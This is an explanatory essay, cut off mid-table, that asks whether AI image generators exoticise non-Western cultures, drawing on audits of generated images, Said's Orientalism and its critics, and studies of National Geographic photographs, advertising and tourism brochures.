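# Orientalism and exoticism as a test for harmful stereotyping in AI-generated images of non-Western cultures

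## Image generators and the charge of exoticism

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces pictures from a written request called a prompt. Some critics accuse these models of exoticism, meaning that they depict non-Western peoples through the features that make them look strange or picturesque to an outsider. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked two generators for pictures of people from sixteen countries doing everyday things. The request for an Egyptian cooking produced a person in a nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, while the request for a Briton cooking produced a person in an apron and a chef's hat.

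The Egyptian picture is plainly inaccurate, but the charge of exoticism goes beyond inaccuracy. Whether it holds depends on whether the pattern is more than ordinary stereotyping, such as showing every Frenchman in a beret, and whether the critique applies to a machine at all. The critique's vocabulary comes from studies of what Western people wrote, painted and photographed, above all Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), and an image generator is not obviously a Western author, or any kind of author.

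The answers are relevant to a large number of images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

### From prompt to picture

An image generator learns from a very large collection of pictures, each paired with text such as a caption, a title or nearby words on a web page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists public internet data, third-party data, and material from users and human trainers, all of it filtered. The card gives no breakdown by country, so outsiders cannot learn from it what share of the pictures of Egypt show kitchens and what share show tombs.

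Both generators in the 2025 audit, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise from the spoiled picture and its text. Over a great many pictures it picks up which shapes and colours tend to go with which words. Making a new picture then takes four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses one called CLIP, which learned from captioned images which words go with which pictures.
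2. The program fills a canvas with random noise.
3. The model estimates which part of the canvas is noise, given the numbers for the prompt, and subtracts a little of it.
4. The program repeats the subtraction until a coherent picture remains.

The blogger alby13 (2025) likens generating an image from noise to chipping a sculpture out of marble. The noise is different each time, so the same prompt gives a new picture. A single odd image therefore proves very little, and auditors ask for many.

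Newer systems work differently. OpenAI (2025) describes the generator it built into ChatGPT that year as autoregressive, meaning it predicts each piece of a picture from the prompt and the pieces already there, much as a language model predicts the next word. The newsletter Interconnects AI guesses that a diffusion model then finishes the rough result. Even less is public about the successor, Images 2.0. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that it plans the composition and can search the web before it draws, and that OpenAI declined to say which of the two designs it uses.

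For the exoticism charge, the designs are alike because each defines a probability distribution over pictures given a prompt, p(picture | prompt), and draws one picture from it. The prompt "a person from Egypt cooking" fixes a nationality and an activity but leaves open the person's age, sex, clothes and headgear, as well as the stove, the walls and the light. A written description need not mention the cook's head, but a picture of the whole person has to show it either bare or covered by something particular. The generator therefore draws this detail from p(headgear | "a person from Egypt cooking"). The result is its default depiction, meaning what a model shows when the prompt names a group or place and leaves the rest open.

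If that distribution matched what Egyptians wear on their heads while cooking, the nemes headcloth would almost never appear. At best, the model could learn from its training data what appears in pictures near the word "Egypt". Many of those pictures may show antiquities, which would plausibly explain the headcloth. This is an inference, because the audit examined only the generators' outputs and not their training data.

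Defaults also appear when the prompt names no place. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) shows that two Google models, Imagen and Parti, produced Western-looking churches for the prompt "a photo of a house of worship". This is the other half of the pattern critics describe, in which one culture is the default and any other has to be named in the prompt.

Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, a step known as prompt revision that most users never see. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from three such systems. The original prompts described ordinary situations, from living rooms to advertising. For Egypt, the most distinctive words that the rewriting added included "pyramid", "sphinx",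 "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph". Prompt revision may therefore introduce stereotypes before image generation begins.

### Stereotypes and representational harm

A stereotype, whether held by a person or shown in a picture, is a generalisation about a social group that takes little account of how its members differ. Researchers on AI fairness treat stereotyping as one kind of representational harm, meaning harm from how a group is portrayed. They contrast this with harm from denying a group goods or opportunities, as when a lending model turns down creditworthy applicants. Engelmann and Susser (2026) explain in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that the field long concentrated on the second kind because most high-stakes systems made predictions that fed into decisions about jobs, credit or parole. An image generator produces only portrayals, and a single model can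 portray any group in any setting.

Dev and colleagues (2021) drew up the usual list of representational harms for software that processes language, in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*. The examples below come from two later studies of image generators. In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues showed generated pictures of India to Indian focus groups. In *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues had university students in Ghana, Nigeria and India look for prompts that produced harmful pictures.

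| Kind of harm | What it means | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Overgeneralised beliefs about a person, taken from the group they belong to | "South Indian street vendor" gave almost only dark-skinned people | Rastogi and colleagues |
| Disparagement | Output that reinforces the idea that a group is worth less or deserves less respect | Requests for everyday local streets, homes and workplaces gave poor and dirty scenes | Rastogi and colleagues |
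| Erasure | A group lacks adequate representation | "Festivals of India" gave Hindu festivals and left out Muslim, Christian, Buddhist and Sikh ones | Ghosh and colleagues (2024) |
| Dehumanisation | Casting a group as "others" and removing signs of shared humanity | The system blocked "Indian Goddess" as sexual content but drew "Indian God" | Ghosh and colleagues (2024) |
| Worse service | The model does its job less well for some groups | A request for a lawyer asleep in a "Boneshaker", a well-known Ghanaian truck, gave a bed | Rastogi and colleagues |

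The rows of the table overlap. Rastogi and colleagues classify the Boneshaker as erasure, along with the result of a prompt for a surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana, which returned a White man operating on a sheep. The most likely cause is the English word "ewe", but the picture both removes the surgeon's ethnicity and fails at the task. The dehumanisation entry is the weakest of the five. A content filter blocked a picture, and the participant objected to the sexualising of women's bodies, which is a real grievance but not the same as denying anyone's humanity. Dev and colleagues had warned that dehumanisation is hard to measure directly because it so often overlaps with disparagement and stereotyping.

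Researchers also disagree about whether erasure is a form of stereotyping. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) treats it as a more extreme form. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) separates the two because stereotyping draws attention to beliefs about what members of a group are essentially like. It also recommends measuring erasure separately from worse service, while acknowledging that they often occur together.

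*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful distinction for judging images. Speech act theory separates what a speaker does in saying something, such as insulting or promising, from the effect on the people who hear it. The paper, which is about language systems, treats the system's behaviour as the first and the harm as the second. If we extend this to images, depicting the headcloth is the behaviour, and any harm lies in what the picture does to the people who see it or the people it depicts. An audit that counts headcloths therefore measures behaviour, and showing harm requires an argument or further evidence.

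Critics have used the word exoticism to describe cases like the Egyptian cook dressed as a pharaoh. Stereotyping, the obvious category, fits only loosely because few people believe that Egyptians cook in such clothes. Disparagement doesn't fit either, because the costume is glamorous.

### How the charge reached AI research

People from the cultures depicted brought the charge of exoticism into the study of image generators. In 2023 Qadri and colleagues ran focus groups with participants from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, who identified exoticisation as a harmful trope, a Western way of showing South Asia as a strange and bizarre land. One participant called the colours "gaudy", and another noticed that pictures of the West had a wider range of palettes.

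At that stage exoticism was one trope among several. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues made it a separate category of harm in 2024, after five focus groups with 25 Indian participants. They defined it as the "overamplification or overrepresentation" of certain features when a model portrays a culture in general terms, often at the expense of accurate detail. They also stressed that these features persist when the prompt changes or asks for something else. For example, a request for Indian women in suits still returned women in saris. *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (2026), a dissertation that draws on focus groups of this kind, argues that a new term was needed because existing lists of AI harms did not describe the pattern adequately.

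Larger audits followed. The 2025 study with the Egyptian cook extended the idea from India to thirteen countries of the Global South and compared them with the United States, Britain and Australia. In 2026 Urman and colleagues tested three commercial systems with 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The same year Rastogi and colleagues published 26,139 prompt-image pairs that participants had flagged. Those participants were trying to make the models fail, so the collection shows what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does in normal use.

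The evidence is newer and narrower than the number of papers suggests. Sourojit Ghosh, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and Sanjana Gautam wrote both the paper that introduced exoticism as a harm and the audit that extended it to thirteen countries, with other co-authors on each. Urman's team, at other universities, provides a more independent check, and its results support part of the charge. The rewriting changed prompts about the United States least, relative to a prompt that names no country, and reduced Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Mexico to familiar props.

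But the same study found that flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few features that recur whatever the subject, was most severe in Swiss and Nordic contexts. The rewriting added "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" to prompts that had nothing to do with mountains. This seems to count as exoticising the Swiss under the 2024 definition, which mentions neither an outsider nor strangeness. Anyone who holds that exoticism is something the West does to everyone else has to either explain this result or use a stricter definition.

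Image generators have also changed since these studies. The 2025 audit used Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3, and OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 3 for retirement in May 2026. Urman and colleagues finished collecting data in April 2026, months before the release of Images 2.6. Assessing today's generators therefore requires new images.

### The order of the judgement

Said's argument and the objections to it come first, because much of the disagreement over AI images repeats an older disagreement over books and paintings. Next come the signs of exoticism, which scholars of painting, magazines and advertising identified well before any machine could produce it. The term is useful only if these signs distinguish exoticism from ordinary stereotyping.

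Researchers then need evidence from prompts run against a comparison group and from the people depicted, who may see the pictures quite differently. If this evidence confirms a pattern, the remedy depends on whether the pattern comes from the training pictures, their captions or the rewritten prompt. The source also affects whether a critique of Western authors can apply to a model trained on data from the web.

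The questions of harm and of what such a test can settle are best left until late. An exotic picture may harm no one, and Engelmann and Susser point out that an accurate picture can still help keep a group subordinate.

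## Said's argument in Orientalism and the objections to it

For most of the word's history, an Orientalist was a scholar of Middle Eastern or Asian languages, or a painter of Middle Eastern scenes. In *The Question of Orientalism*, the historian Bernard Lewis (1982) recalls that the scholars' international congress voted in 1973 to abolish the name, partly because scholars from Asia thought it absurd to call an Indian who studied India an Orientalist. Five years later Edward Said, a Palestinian professor of comparative literature at Columbia University, used the word as an accusation in his book *Orientalism*.

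*Orientalism* deals mainly with how British, French and later American writers portrayed Arabs and Islam, and it leaves out most of India, China and Japan. Critics who apply its argument to AI-generated images of Ghana or Mexico are extending it by analogy. That may be reasonable, but Said based his argument on a particular history of conquest and scholarship, so critics need to check whether other histories resemble it.

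### Three meanings of one word

Said uses "Orientalism" for three things that he thinks depend on one another. The first is an academic field that includes anyone who teaches, writes about or researches the Orient. The second is a style of thought in which writers, among them Aeschylus, Dante, Victor Hugo and Marx, start from a basic division between East and West and build theories, epics, novels and political descriptions on it. The third is an institution, dating roughly from the late eighteenth century, that described the East, taught about it, settled it and ruled it. Said calls this "a Western style for dominating, restructuring, and having authority over the Orient".

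A 1910 speech by Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, contains all three. Defending the British occupation of Egypt in the House of Commons, he drew on scholarship, divided the world into two kinds of people and justified the rule of one by the other. He said the British knew Egypt's civilisation better than that of any other country, and he praised it lavishly, saying it had passed its prime while the history of his own race was still lost in prehistory. But he also said that Egypt's great centuries had all passed under absolute rulers, and that nobody would find a trace of self-government anywhere in the East. His admiration did not weaken the case for occupation. The generated image of the Egyptian cook in a pharaoh's headcloth is flattering in much the same way.

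### How writers produced an Orient

Said takes the term "discourse" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. It means, roughly, an organised body of statements, along with the institutions behind them, that limits what anyone can say about a subject and expect others to believe. European accounts of the Orient gained their authority largely through citation. Edward William Lane, an English scholar who had lived in Egypt, published an account of Egyptian manners and customs that later travellers treated as indispensable. The poet Gérard de Nerval copied passages from it word for word to describe village scenes in Syria. A reader of both books would find that they agreed, and might well take this as confirmation that they were accurate.

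Over time the borrowing became consensus. In the chapter *Orientalism now*, Said describes how certain types of statement came to seem correct to specialists, who built their research on them, and how this body of work then influenced newcomers. He also distinguishes manifest from latent Orientalism. Manifest Orientalism is the set of views that writers state about Eastern languages, history or society, which change as scholars refute one another. Latent Orientalism is the underlying, almost unconscious conviction that the East is separate, backward and passive, and it hardly changes. The distinction explains how a field could correct its mistakes for a century without questioning its basic assumptions. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a determined critic can find a latent conviction beneath almost any stated view.

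When Said claims that this discourse produced the Orient, he means that European writers created the single thing called "the Orient", and that later visitors saw the place through it. He accepts that people in the East have lives and customs with, in his words, a "brute reality" greater than anything the West could say about them. Said opens the book with a French journalist in Beirut during the civil war of 1975–76, when residents were losing their homes. The journalist wrote with regret that the gutted city centre had once seemed to belong to the Orient of Chateaubriand and Nerval, a place in French literature.

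### Flaubert and Kuchuk Hanem

The novelist Gustave Flaubert travelled up the Nile in 1850 and, at Esna, paid for a night with a dancer and courtesan. He wrote about her in his travel notes and letters under the name Kuchuk Hanem, which is Turkish for "little lady" and closer to a form of address than a personal name. In a letter to his lover, the poet Louise Colet, he generalised from her, writing that the Oriental woman was a machine who made no distinction between one man and another.

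Said argues that Flaubert could pay for the company of the Egyptian courtesan Kuchuk Hanem, and then speak for her, because he was foreign, male and comparatively rich. She left no account of her feelings or her past, so Flaubert supplied one and told his readers in what way she was "typically Oriental". Said sees her as the basis for the sensual women in Flaubert's later fiction, and credits the encounter with producing a widely influential model of the Oriental woman.

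In this example, one person becomes a type, someone else describes her, and who gets to describe whom depends on money and nationality. Said goes further and holds that Flaubert's position "fairly stands for the pattern of relative strength between East and West". Said, too, is making Kuchuk Hanem a representative figure, although for a very different purpose. Generalizing this far from one night in Esna needs the support of the hundreds of pages of other cases in the book.

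### Why an accurate picture can still be Orientalist

Said's objection to Flaubert would hold even if Flaubert had got every detail right, because it concerns who speaks for whom. He tells critics to examine style, setting, narrative devices and historical circumstances, and "not the correctness of the representation nor its fidelity to some great original". He also warns against treating Orientalism as a structure of lies that would disappear once somebody told the truth. Said admires the brilliant detail of Lane's book, for example, but still counts it among the works that gave Europeans authority over Egypt.

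Said objected to an article by Lewis on Islamic terms for revolution, which explained that the root of *thawra*, the usual modern Arabic word, meant to rise up, "e.g. of a camel". Said saw contempt and an elaborate sexual insinuation in the example. Lewis answered that he had followed the classical Arabic dictionaries. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in August 1982, Said conceded that some dictionaries mentioned the camel, but pointed out that it usually took up a line or two out of several pages, and doubted that it meant anything to people who use the word today. The sexual reading is hard to believe, but the complaint about proportion is much stronger, because a true detail can mislead when a writer picks it over many others that would have been more useful to the reader.

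A true statement about a people can also mislead when it is treated as permanent. Said attacks the claim that the unseen world is more real to "the Oriental" than to Western peoples. The Syrian philosopher Sadik Jalal al-'Azm, in *Orientalism and orientalism in reverse* (1981), thinks this was broadly true of ordinary people in Cairo and Damascus compared with those in New York and Paris. The error was to treat a fact about the present as a fact about Eastern nature, when the unseen had been just as real to Europeans before the break-up of Christendom.

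If the complaint is about domination, correcting the pictures won't resolve it. In *Orientalism Reconsidered*, Said (1985) criticised governments that tried to improve the image of Arabs and Islam in Western media without addressing the politics behind it. Some were unpopular regimes, and the campaign drew attention away from their own abuses.

A critic who says that accuracy is no defence against a charge of Orientalism rules out the easiest way to disprove the charge, and so needs to support it with some other kind of evidence. Said looks for this evidence in the history of who occupied which country, who cited whom, and which officials used which books. A critic who adopts his conclusion without doing comparable work has very little support for it.

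### Whether there is a real Orient to get wrong

In *The Predicament of Culture* (1988), James Clifford, a historian of anthropology, objected that Said often writes as though Western authors had distorted a real Orient but elsewhere denies that one exists. Flaubert and Lane could have distorted the Orient only if there was a real one, and in that case Said should say something about what it is like or how an outsider could come to know it.

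Both positions are in the book. Said writes in the introduction that it would be wrong to think of the Orient as merely an idea. Yet al-’Azm quotes a later passage in which Said doubts that there can be "a true representation of anything", because every representation is intertwined with the language and politics of whoever makes it.

In 1985 Said compared the Orient to Shakespeare. He argued that no fixed Shakespeare exists apart from the editors, actors and readers who have interpreted the plays, though it would go too far to say that Shakespeare has no independent existence. He argued that Arabs and Islam are likewise "communities of interpretation", whose members disagree violently over what they are. In his 2003 preface he repeated that he had no "real" Orient to argue for.

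This answers Clifford only in part. One can consistently hold that Cairo and its people are real and that "the Orient" is a bad category for describing them. But Said would have done better without his sweeping doubt about all representation, since it would undermine his own descriptions too. His argument doesn't need that doubt, and neither does a judgement about images, because there are facts about what Egyptians wear to cook, whatever anyone thinks of the Orient.

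Clifford also complained that Said offers no alternative way of studying other cultures. Said had already acknowledged this, calling the search for alternatives perhaps the most important task of all and listing it among those the book had left "embarrassingly incomplete".

### Errors, Germans and curious scholars

Lewis was a leading historian of the Middle East and one of Said's targets. He begins by imagining Greek patriots who denounce classicists as enemies of Greece, then disputes Said's facts. Said writes that Muslim armies conquered Turkey before North Africa, but they conquered Turkey some four centuries after North Africa. Said also mistranslates a line of Goethe, turning "God's is the Orient" into "God is the Orient". He claims that Britain and France dominated the eastern Mediterranean from the end of the seventeenth century, when the Ottomans ruled it. Said's long reply contests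 several of Lewis's points but does not address these three.

Such mistakes damage Said's authority more than his argument. The objection about German scholarship is more serious. Lewis argues that German Arabists contributed at least as much as the British and French, although Germany had no Arab empire. If European scholars studied the East as part of ruling it, Germany should have produced little scholarship. Cambridge also founded its chair of Arabic in 1633, long before Britain ruled any Arabs.

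Said's answers to the objection that he neglected German scholarship are hard to reconcile. In 1978 he wrote that a study of academic Orientalism that neglected the Germans deserved reproach, and he reproached himself. He later told Lewis that he was studying the relationship between scholarship and the two main imperial powers, and that the Germans had developed an outlook the British and French had already established. Lewis replied that Arabic studies had begun as early in Germany as in France, and earlier than in Britain. By 1985 Said was calling the objection superficial or trivial.

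Lewis seems right about the origins of the field. If Germans studied Arabic without an empire, then empire can't explain why Europeans in general studied it. But Said can still claim, more narrowly, that British and French officials used this scholarship in governing, and that Germans shared a habit of speaking with authority about the East. The two men nearly agree at one point. Said calls it idiotic to describe Orientalism as a conspiracy, and Lewis says that scholarship and empire are obviously connected and that nobody had yet studied the connection seriously.

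The British historian Robert Irwin defended Orientalist scholars in *For Lust of Knowing* (2006), published three years after Said's death. According to the Middle East Institute's summary, Irwin portrays them as passionate curiosity seekers rather than dupes of a discourse or of colonial policy. But Said's theory doesn't require bad motives, and he had praised the learning of several of the scholars Irwin defends. A scholar may study Arabic grammar out of love for the subject and still write a book that an occupying official finds useful. Irwin's portraits do undermine the habit, common among Said's followers, of inferring scholars' motives from how their work was used.

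A letter from the Harvard art historian Oleg Grabar to The New York Review of Books may be the most useful contribution to the quarrel. Grabar agreed with Lewis on nearly every point but said Lewis had failed to ask why so many young Muslim scholars found the attack convincing. His explanation was that Orientalists knew the past and too often substituted it for the present. Nobody would explain contemporary France by the passage from Romanesque to Gothic, yet writers consistently explained the Muslim world this way. An image generator makes the same substitution when it shows a modern cook dressed as a pharaoh.

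### An undivided West

Aijaz Ahmad, a Marxist literary critic in Delhi, attacked Said from the left in *In Theory* (1992). He argued that Said portrays the West as holding a single attitude from ancient Athens to modern Washington, with no class divisions and few dissenters. On this reading, Said gives the West an essence, even though his book opposes dividing the world into two essences. Ahmad also objected that the colonised appear in *Orientalism* almost only as people whom Europeans describe, though they read these descriptions, argued with them and sometimes adopted them.

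Al-’Azm had made the historical part of this case a decade earlier. He argued that Orientalism is either a product of modern Europe, which grew with its trade and conquests, or a permanent tendency of the European mind that goes back to Homer. He warned that the second view gives the old division between East and West the ancient roots it claims. Said's own dates don't settle which view he held. In the book, he dates the institution from the late eighteenth century and the style of thought from antiquity. When Lewis pressed him, Said replied that he dated Orientalism from 1312, the year a church council decided to establish chairs of Arabic and other languages.

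In his 1994 afterword, Said protested that readers had wrongly taken Orientalism as a symbol of the entire West, and the book as an attack on it. He had grounds for this, since the introduction distinguishes British, French, German and American experience, and in 1985 he rejected the labels "Orient" and "Occident". He accepted the objection that the book left the colonised silent, and *Culture and Imperialism* (1993) deals at length with the resistance it had omitted. But the claim of a continuous tradition from Aeschylus to the present remains the weakest part of *Orientalism*. An argument about images can drop that claim and start from particular pictures, makers and markets.

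### Orientalism in reverse

Al-'Azm agreed with most of Said's argument, which makes his criticisms harder to dismiss. He noticed that Said himself says all cultures misrepresent foreigners by reshaping what is strange into something familiar. To illustrate this, al-'Azm took Said's paragraph on how medieval Christians misunderstood Muhammad, by assuming he was to Islam what Christ was to Christianity, and rewrote it with the religions exchanged. The new version works just as well, since medieval Muslims took Christ for an ordinary prophet. So Orientalism has to be distinguished by power rather than by distortion alone, since the West came to govern the people it was describing.

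Al-’Azm also thought that Said credited words with too much influence. Said treats the Suez Canal as the logical conclusion of Orientalist thought, whereas al-’Azm would look first to British and French interests and rivalry. He also objected to Said's treatment of Marx, arguing that Marx saw British rule in India as both destructive and revolutionary because he saw capitalism that way everywhere, including in Europe, and not because he relied on Orientalist ideas. According to *Orientalism in reverse*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, several critics who accepted Said's central thesis also thought him unfair to Marx. The same general worry applies to images, because being able to imagine how a stereotyped picture might shape policy or behaviour does not show that it does.

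Al-’Azm used the phrase "Orientalism in reverse" for Easterners who accept the Orientalists' belief that East and West have fixed essences but reverse the judgment of which is better. His example is a Syrian writer who observed that *insān*, Arabic for "man", is related to words for companionship. The writer concluded that the Arab mind innately grasps that man is a social being, unlike the European mind of Thomas Hobbes, for whom every man is a wolf to other men. Al-’Azm pointed out that the writer was ranking Arabs above Europeans by the Orientalists' own method of inferring a people's eternal character from its vocabulary.

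Said did not dispute this. He had already warned formerly colonised peoples of the "dangers and temptations" of applying the same structure to themselves or to others, and in 1985 he criticised the idea that only insiders may write about a group. Who is speaking matters a good deal to Said, but both men's arguments imply that an Egyptian photographer or an Indian developer can still produce an essentialising image, one that turns people into a type.

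### What a picture can show

Said analysed what he called the surface of texts, and much of that method also applies to images. Costume, setting, pose and light serve some of the same purposes as style and figures of speech in prose. The rest of his charge concerns circumstances that the image does not show. A portrait of a dancer at Esna would look the same whether Flaubert had commissioned it as a souvenir or she had ordered it to advertise herself.

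| Part of the charge | What images can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One person stands for a people | The same dress or role recurs across many images, whatever the prompt asks for | Whether viewers take the figure as typical |
| The past stands for the present | Ancient or ceremonial objects appear in everyday modern scenes | How common those objects are in daily life there |
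| Depictions repeat earlier depictions | Motifs match those of older paintings or travel books | Which pictures and captions the model learned from |
| Outsiders speak for the people shown | Very little | Who built the system, and whether the people shown had any say |
| The portrayal supports domination | Very little | Who uses the images, on whom, and to what effect |

Even the visible signs usually need a set of images, because one woman in a sari is just a woman in a sari.

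Critics have often skipped the evidence in the right-hand column. Frieze's *Revisiting Edward Said's ‘Orientalism’ 40 Years On* describes how the book's influence led critics to police art for authenticity, and how this new orthodoxy sometimes became as confining as the old one. Said's argument doesn't justify that policing, because he refused to say what an authentic Orient would look like. A judge who marks down every image with a veil or temple is enforcing a stereotype about what modern people should wear and where they should pray.

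Said's emphasis on power also helps distinguish the Swiss chalets that prompt revision added from the Egyptian pyramids. Both reduce a country to a stereotype, but no foreign power has justified governing the Swiss by claiming this kind of knowledge about them. Said would require a relationship of that kind before calling the images Orientalist.

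## The signs of exoticism in painting, magazines and advertising

The cover of *Orientalism* carried *The Snake Charmer*, a painting by the French artist Jean-Léon Gérôme in which a nude boy, seen from behind, handles a python while a group of men watches. Said never discusses the picture, as the Financial Times (2026) points out. The art historian Linda Nochlin discussed it in her essay "The Imaginary Orient" (1983), and other scholars later looked for similar faults in magazine photographs, advertisements and holiday brochures. Their work turned a critique of scholarship and empire into a set of signs to look for in a picture.

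### What Gérôme left out

Nochlin read a small number of paintings closely, and much of her argument concerns what they omit. Gérôme painted *The Snake Charmer* around 1879, after decades of Ottoman legal reform and railway building, but nothing in the painting dates it, and it shows what Nochlin called "a world without change". Gérôme also left out Westerners. Nochlin held that Europeans never appear in picturesque views of this kind, although Europeans painted and bought them, so the viewer sees no sign of how a Western observer came to be there.

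She also objected to the finish. Gérôme hid his brushstrokes and painted the tiles with great precision, so the scene looks like something he witnessed, but he assembled it from different sources. Smarthistory's *Jean-Léon Gérôme, The Snake Charmer* traces the parts to Balkan costume, Persian or possibly Indian armour, Turkish tiles and a street act from Cairo, which Gérôme moved indoors and onto a prayer rug. According to the catalogue of the Clark Art Institute, which owns the painting, photographers who travelled with him also supplied source material for his pictures. The accurate details made the invented scene believable. A photorealistic generated image has much the same effect on the viewer, since it looks like a photograph of a scene that no camera recorded.

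In a rebuttal in the Swedish magazine Axess, the writer places the scene in Turkey and points out that France had no colonial presence there for Gérôme to conceal. That is right about colonies, although British and French armies had passed through Istanbul on their way to the Crimea in the 1850s. More generally, any painting leaves out nearly everything, so the absence of a railway from a picture of a snake charmer means little by itself. An omission becomes evidence when it recurs across many pictures of many subjects, but Nochlin hand-picked her examples, so they don't show how often it recurs.

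### Counting photographs in *National Geographic*

Random selection removes that last problem. The anthropologists Catherine Lutz and Jane Collins used it in *Reading National Geographic* (1993) to study how an American magazine with over 10 million subscribing households pictured the non-Western world. Rose's *Visual Methodologies* (2001) explains that they drew one photograph at random from each of 594 articles published between 1950 and 1986. Two people then coded the pictures independently, labelling them from a fixed list of 22 categories that included smiling, skin colour, dress, nudity, ritual, weapons, signs of wealth, tools or machinery, and whether the main person looked at the camera. The coders agreed 86 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

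Lutz and Collins drew four themes from the counts: the magazine made non-Western people look exotic, idealised, close to nature and sexualised. They inferred idealisation, which the coders did not record directly, from the many smiles and small groups, the rarity of violence, and the preference for people who were neither very rich nor very poor.

This inference is the weakest part of the study. *Soft-Focus Lens on Ethnic Facts*, a 1993 review in The Christian Science Monitor, called the book muddled and thought it excessive to find cultural supremacy behind every image. The review also mentions the magazine's 1915 promise to print only information "of a kindly nature" about any country or people. Editors who kept that promise would have portrayed Americans cheerfully too. Lutz and Collins sampled only articles about non-Western people, so they could not tell whether the magazine idealised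 foreigners in particular or portrayed everyone cheerfully.

Lutz and Collins's evidence on who looks at the camera is more convincing. In an earlier article, *The Photograph as an Intersection of Gazes* (1991), they reported that someone looked at the camera in 24 per cent of 468 photographs. Children, old people, poor people, people with very dark skin and people in local rather than Western dress did so more often than others. Lutz and Collins connect this with a convention of older European portraiture, in which respectable sitters turned aside and the lower classes faced front. They take the direct look as a sign that the person is available for inspection.

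They also considered whether people stare at cameras because cameras are unfamiliar, but country people didn't look more often than city people, and the rate didn't change as cameras spread. Selection by the editors seems more likely, because a photographer on an average assignment took about 11,000 pictures and the magazine printed 30 or 40. But a staff member told them that children approach photographers more fearlessly, and nobody can rule that out from the published pictures alone.

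A count of the magazine's photographs showed that Westerners became much rarer after 1969, an absence of the sort Nochlin had noticed by eye in paintings. Two explanations fit the timing. The magazine's staff said that pictures of the intrepid author looked outdated now that readers travelled themselves. Lutz and Collins point to the Vietnam War and the end of empire, which made the Third World look less welcoming to Americans.

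The evidence on colour is weak. Rituals tended to appear in colour photographs, which led Lutz and Collins to call colour "the vehicle of spectacle". But their test gave a p-value of 0.083, which means that if colour and ritual were unrelated, a link at least this strong would still appear about one time in twelve. Most researchers would not consider that statistically significant.

### Advertisements and brochures

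Advertisements have a known purpose, so it is easier to tell what their pictures of foreigners are for. In *Culture and the Ad* (1994), the anthropologist William O'Barr examined advertisements from the 1929 *National Geographic*, two early travel manuals for amateur photographers, and images of Black and Japanese people in American advertising. He interpreted them one by one and did no quantitative analysis. He concluded that advertisements for ordinary products also teach their audience how to regard outsiders, usually as inferiors. O'Barr also included Japanese portrayals of white Americans, which show that this habit is not confined to the West.

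In *Ethical issues of global marketing*, the marketing scholars Borgerson and Schroeder (2002) studied the "exotic Other" in advertising, tourist promotion and music packaging. They call such images "bad faith", an existentialist term for treating a person as a thing with a fixed nature. They interpret what an image implies about the kind of being it shows, and deliberately do not use consumers' responses.

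*An ethics of representation for international marketing communication* (Schroeder and Borgerson, 2005) sets out four conventions to watch for: face-ism, idealisation, exoticisation and exclusion. Face-ism means giving men more prominent faces than women. Researchers can measure it by dividing the height of the head by the height of the visible figure. Exoticisation has no equivalent measure, which causes most of the disagreement over generated images.

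Charlotte Echtner and Pushkala Prasad (2003) compared tourism brochures for different Third World countries and found three versions of the exotic, which they call myths. Brochures for places such as Egypt and India presented the country as unchanged, a land of monuments whose great events were over. Beach destinations such as Jamaica and Fiji appeared as unrestrained, offering unlimited pleasure and service. Kenya and other safari countries appeared as uncivilised, with wilderness and primitive peoples for the visitor to explore. A critic who looks only for ruins and robes would therefore miss exoticised images of the Caribbean.

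Brochures also overstate the evidence for exoticism, because they are made to sell holidays. A brochure for Paris would leave out ordinary life too, and some countries' own tourist boards use the same exotic imagery. The pattern is stronger evidence when it also appears outside brochures. Bandyopadhyay (2009) cites several earlier studies that found Western travel writing describing Third World places as unspoiled, mystical and stagnant.

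### Another time, another kind of person

Anthropologists have also written about other peoples as if they belonged to the past, much like the brochures with their "unchanged" countries. In *Time and the Other* (1983), the anthropologist Johannes Fabian noticed a contradiction in how his colleagues worked. During fieldwork, they talked with the people they studied as contemporaries. When they wrote up the results at home, they used words such as "primitive" and "tribal", which placed the same people in an earlier stage of human development. Fabian called this the "denial of coevalness", meaning the denial that these people live in the same time as the anthropologist.

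Fabian was writing about prose, and a photograph has no tense, but a series of photographs can create the same effect. In *National Geographic magazine and the Eskimo stereotype*, Wheelersburg examined the magazine's Arctic photographs from 1949 to 1990. For four decades they repeated the themes that Robert Peary's expeditions had made popular around 1900, especially traditional clothing and the hunting of sea mammals. Many of these photographs may have been truthful, since Arctic peoples did hunt seals in the 1980s, but the magazine's selection of subjects distorted the overall picture. Wheelersburg also suggests that the magazine helped teach the stereotype to American students, which the photographs alone can't confirm.

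*The Spectacle of the 'Other'*, a 1997 chapter by the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, examines when a simplified picture becomes objectionable. Hall argues that everybody needs types, which are simple, easily recognised characterisations such as "waiter" or "tourist", to make sense of the world. A stereotype goes further by reducing people to a few traits, treating those traits as natural and permanent, and dividing the normal from the abnormal. Hall adds that stereotyping tends to occur where power is very unequal.

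### Six signs

Taken together, these studies yield six signs. The examples come mostly from the pictures that the scholars discussed.

| Sign | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
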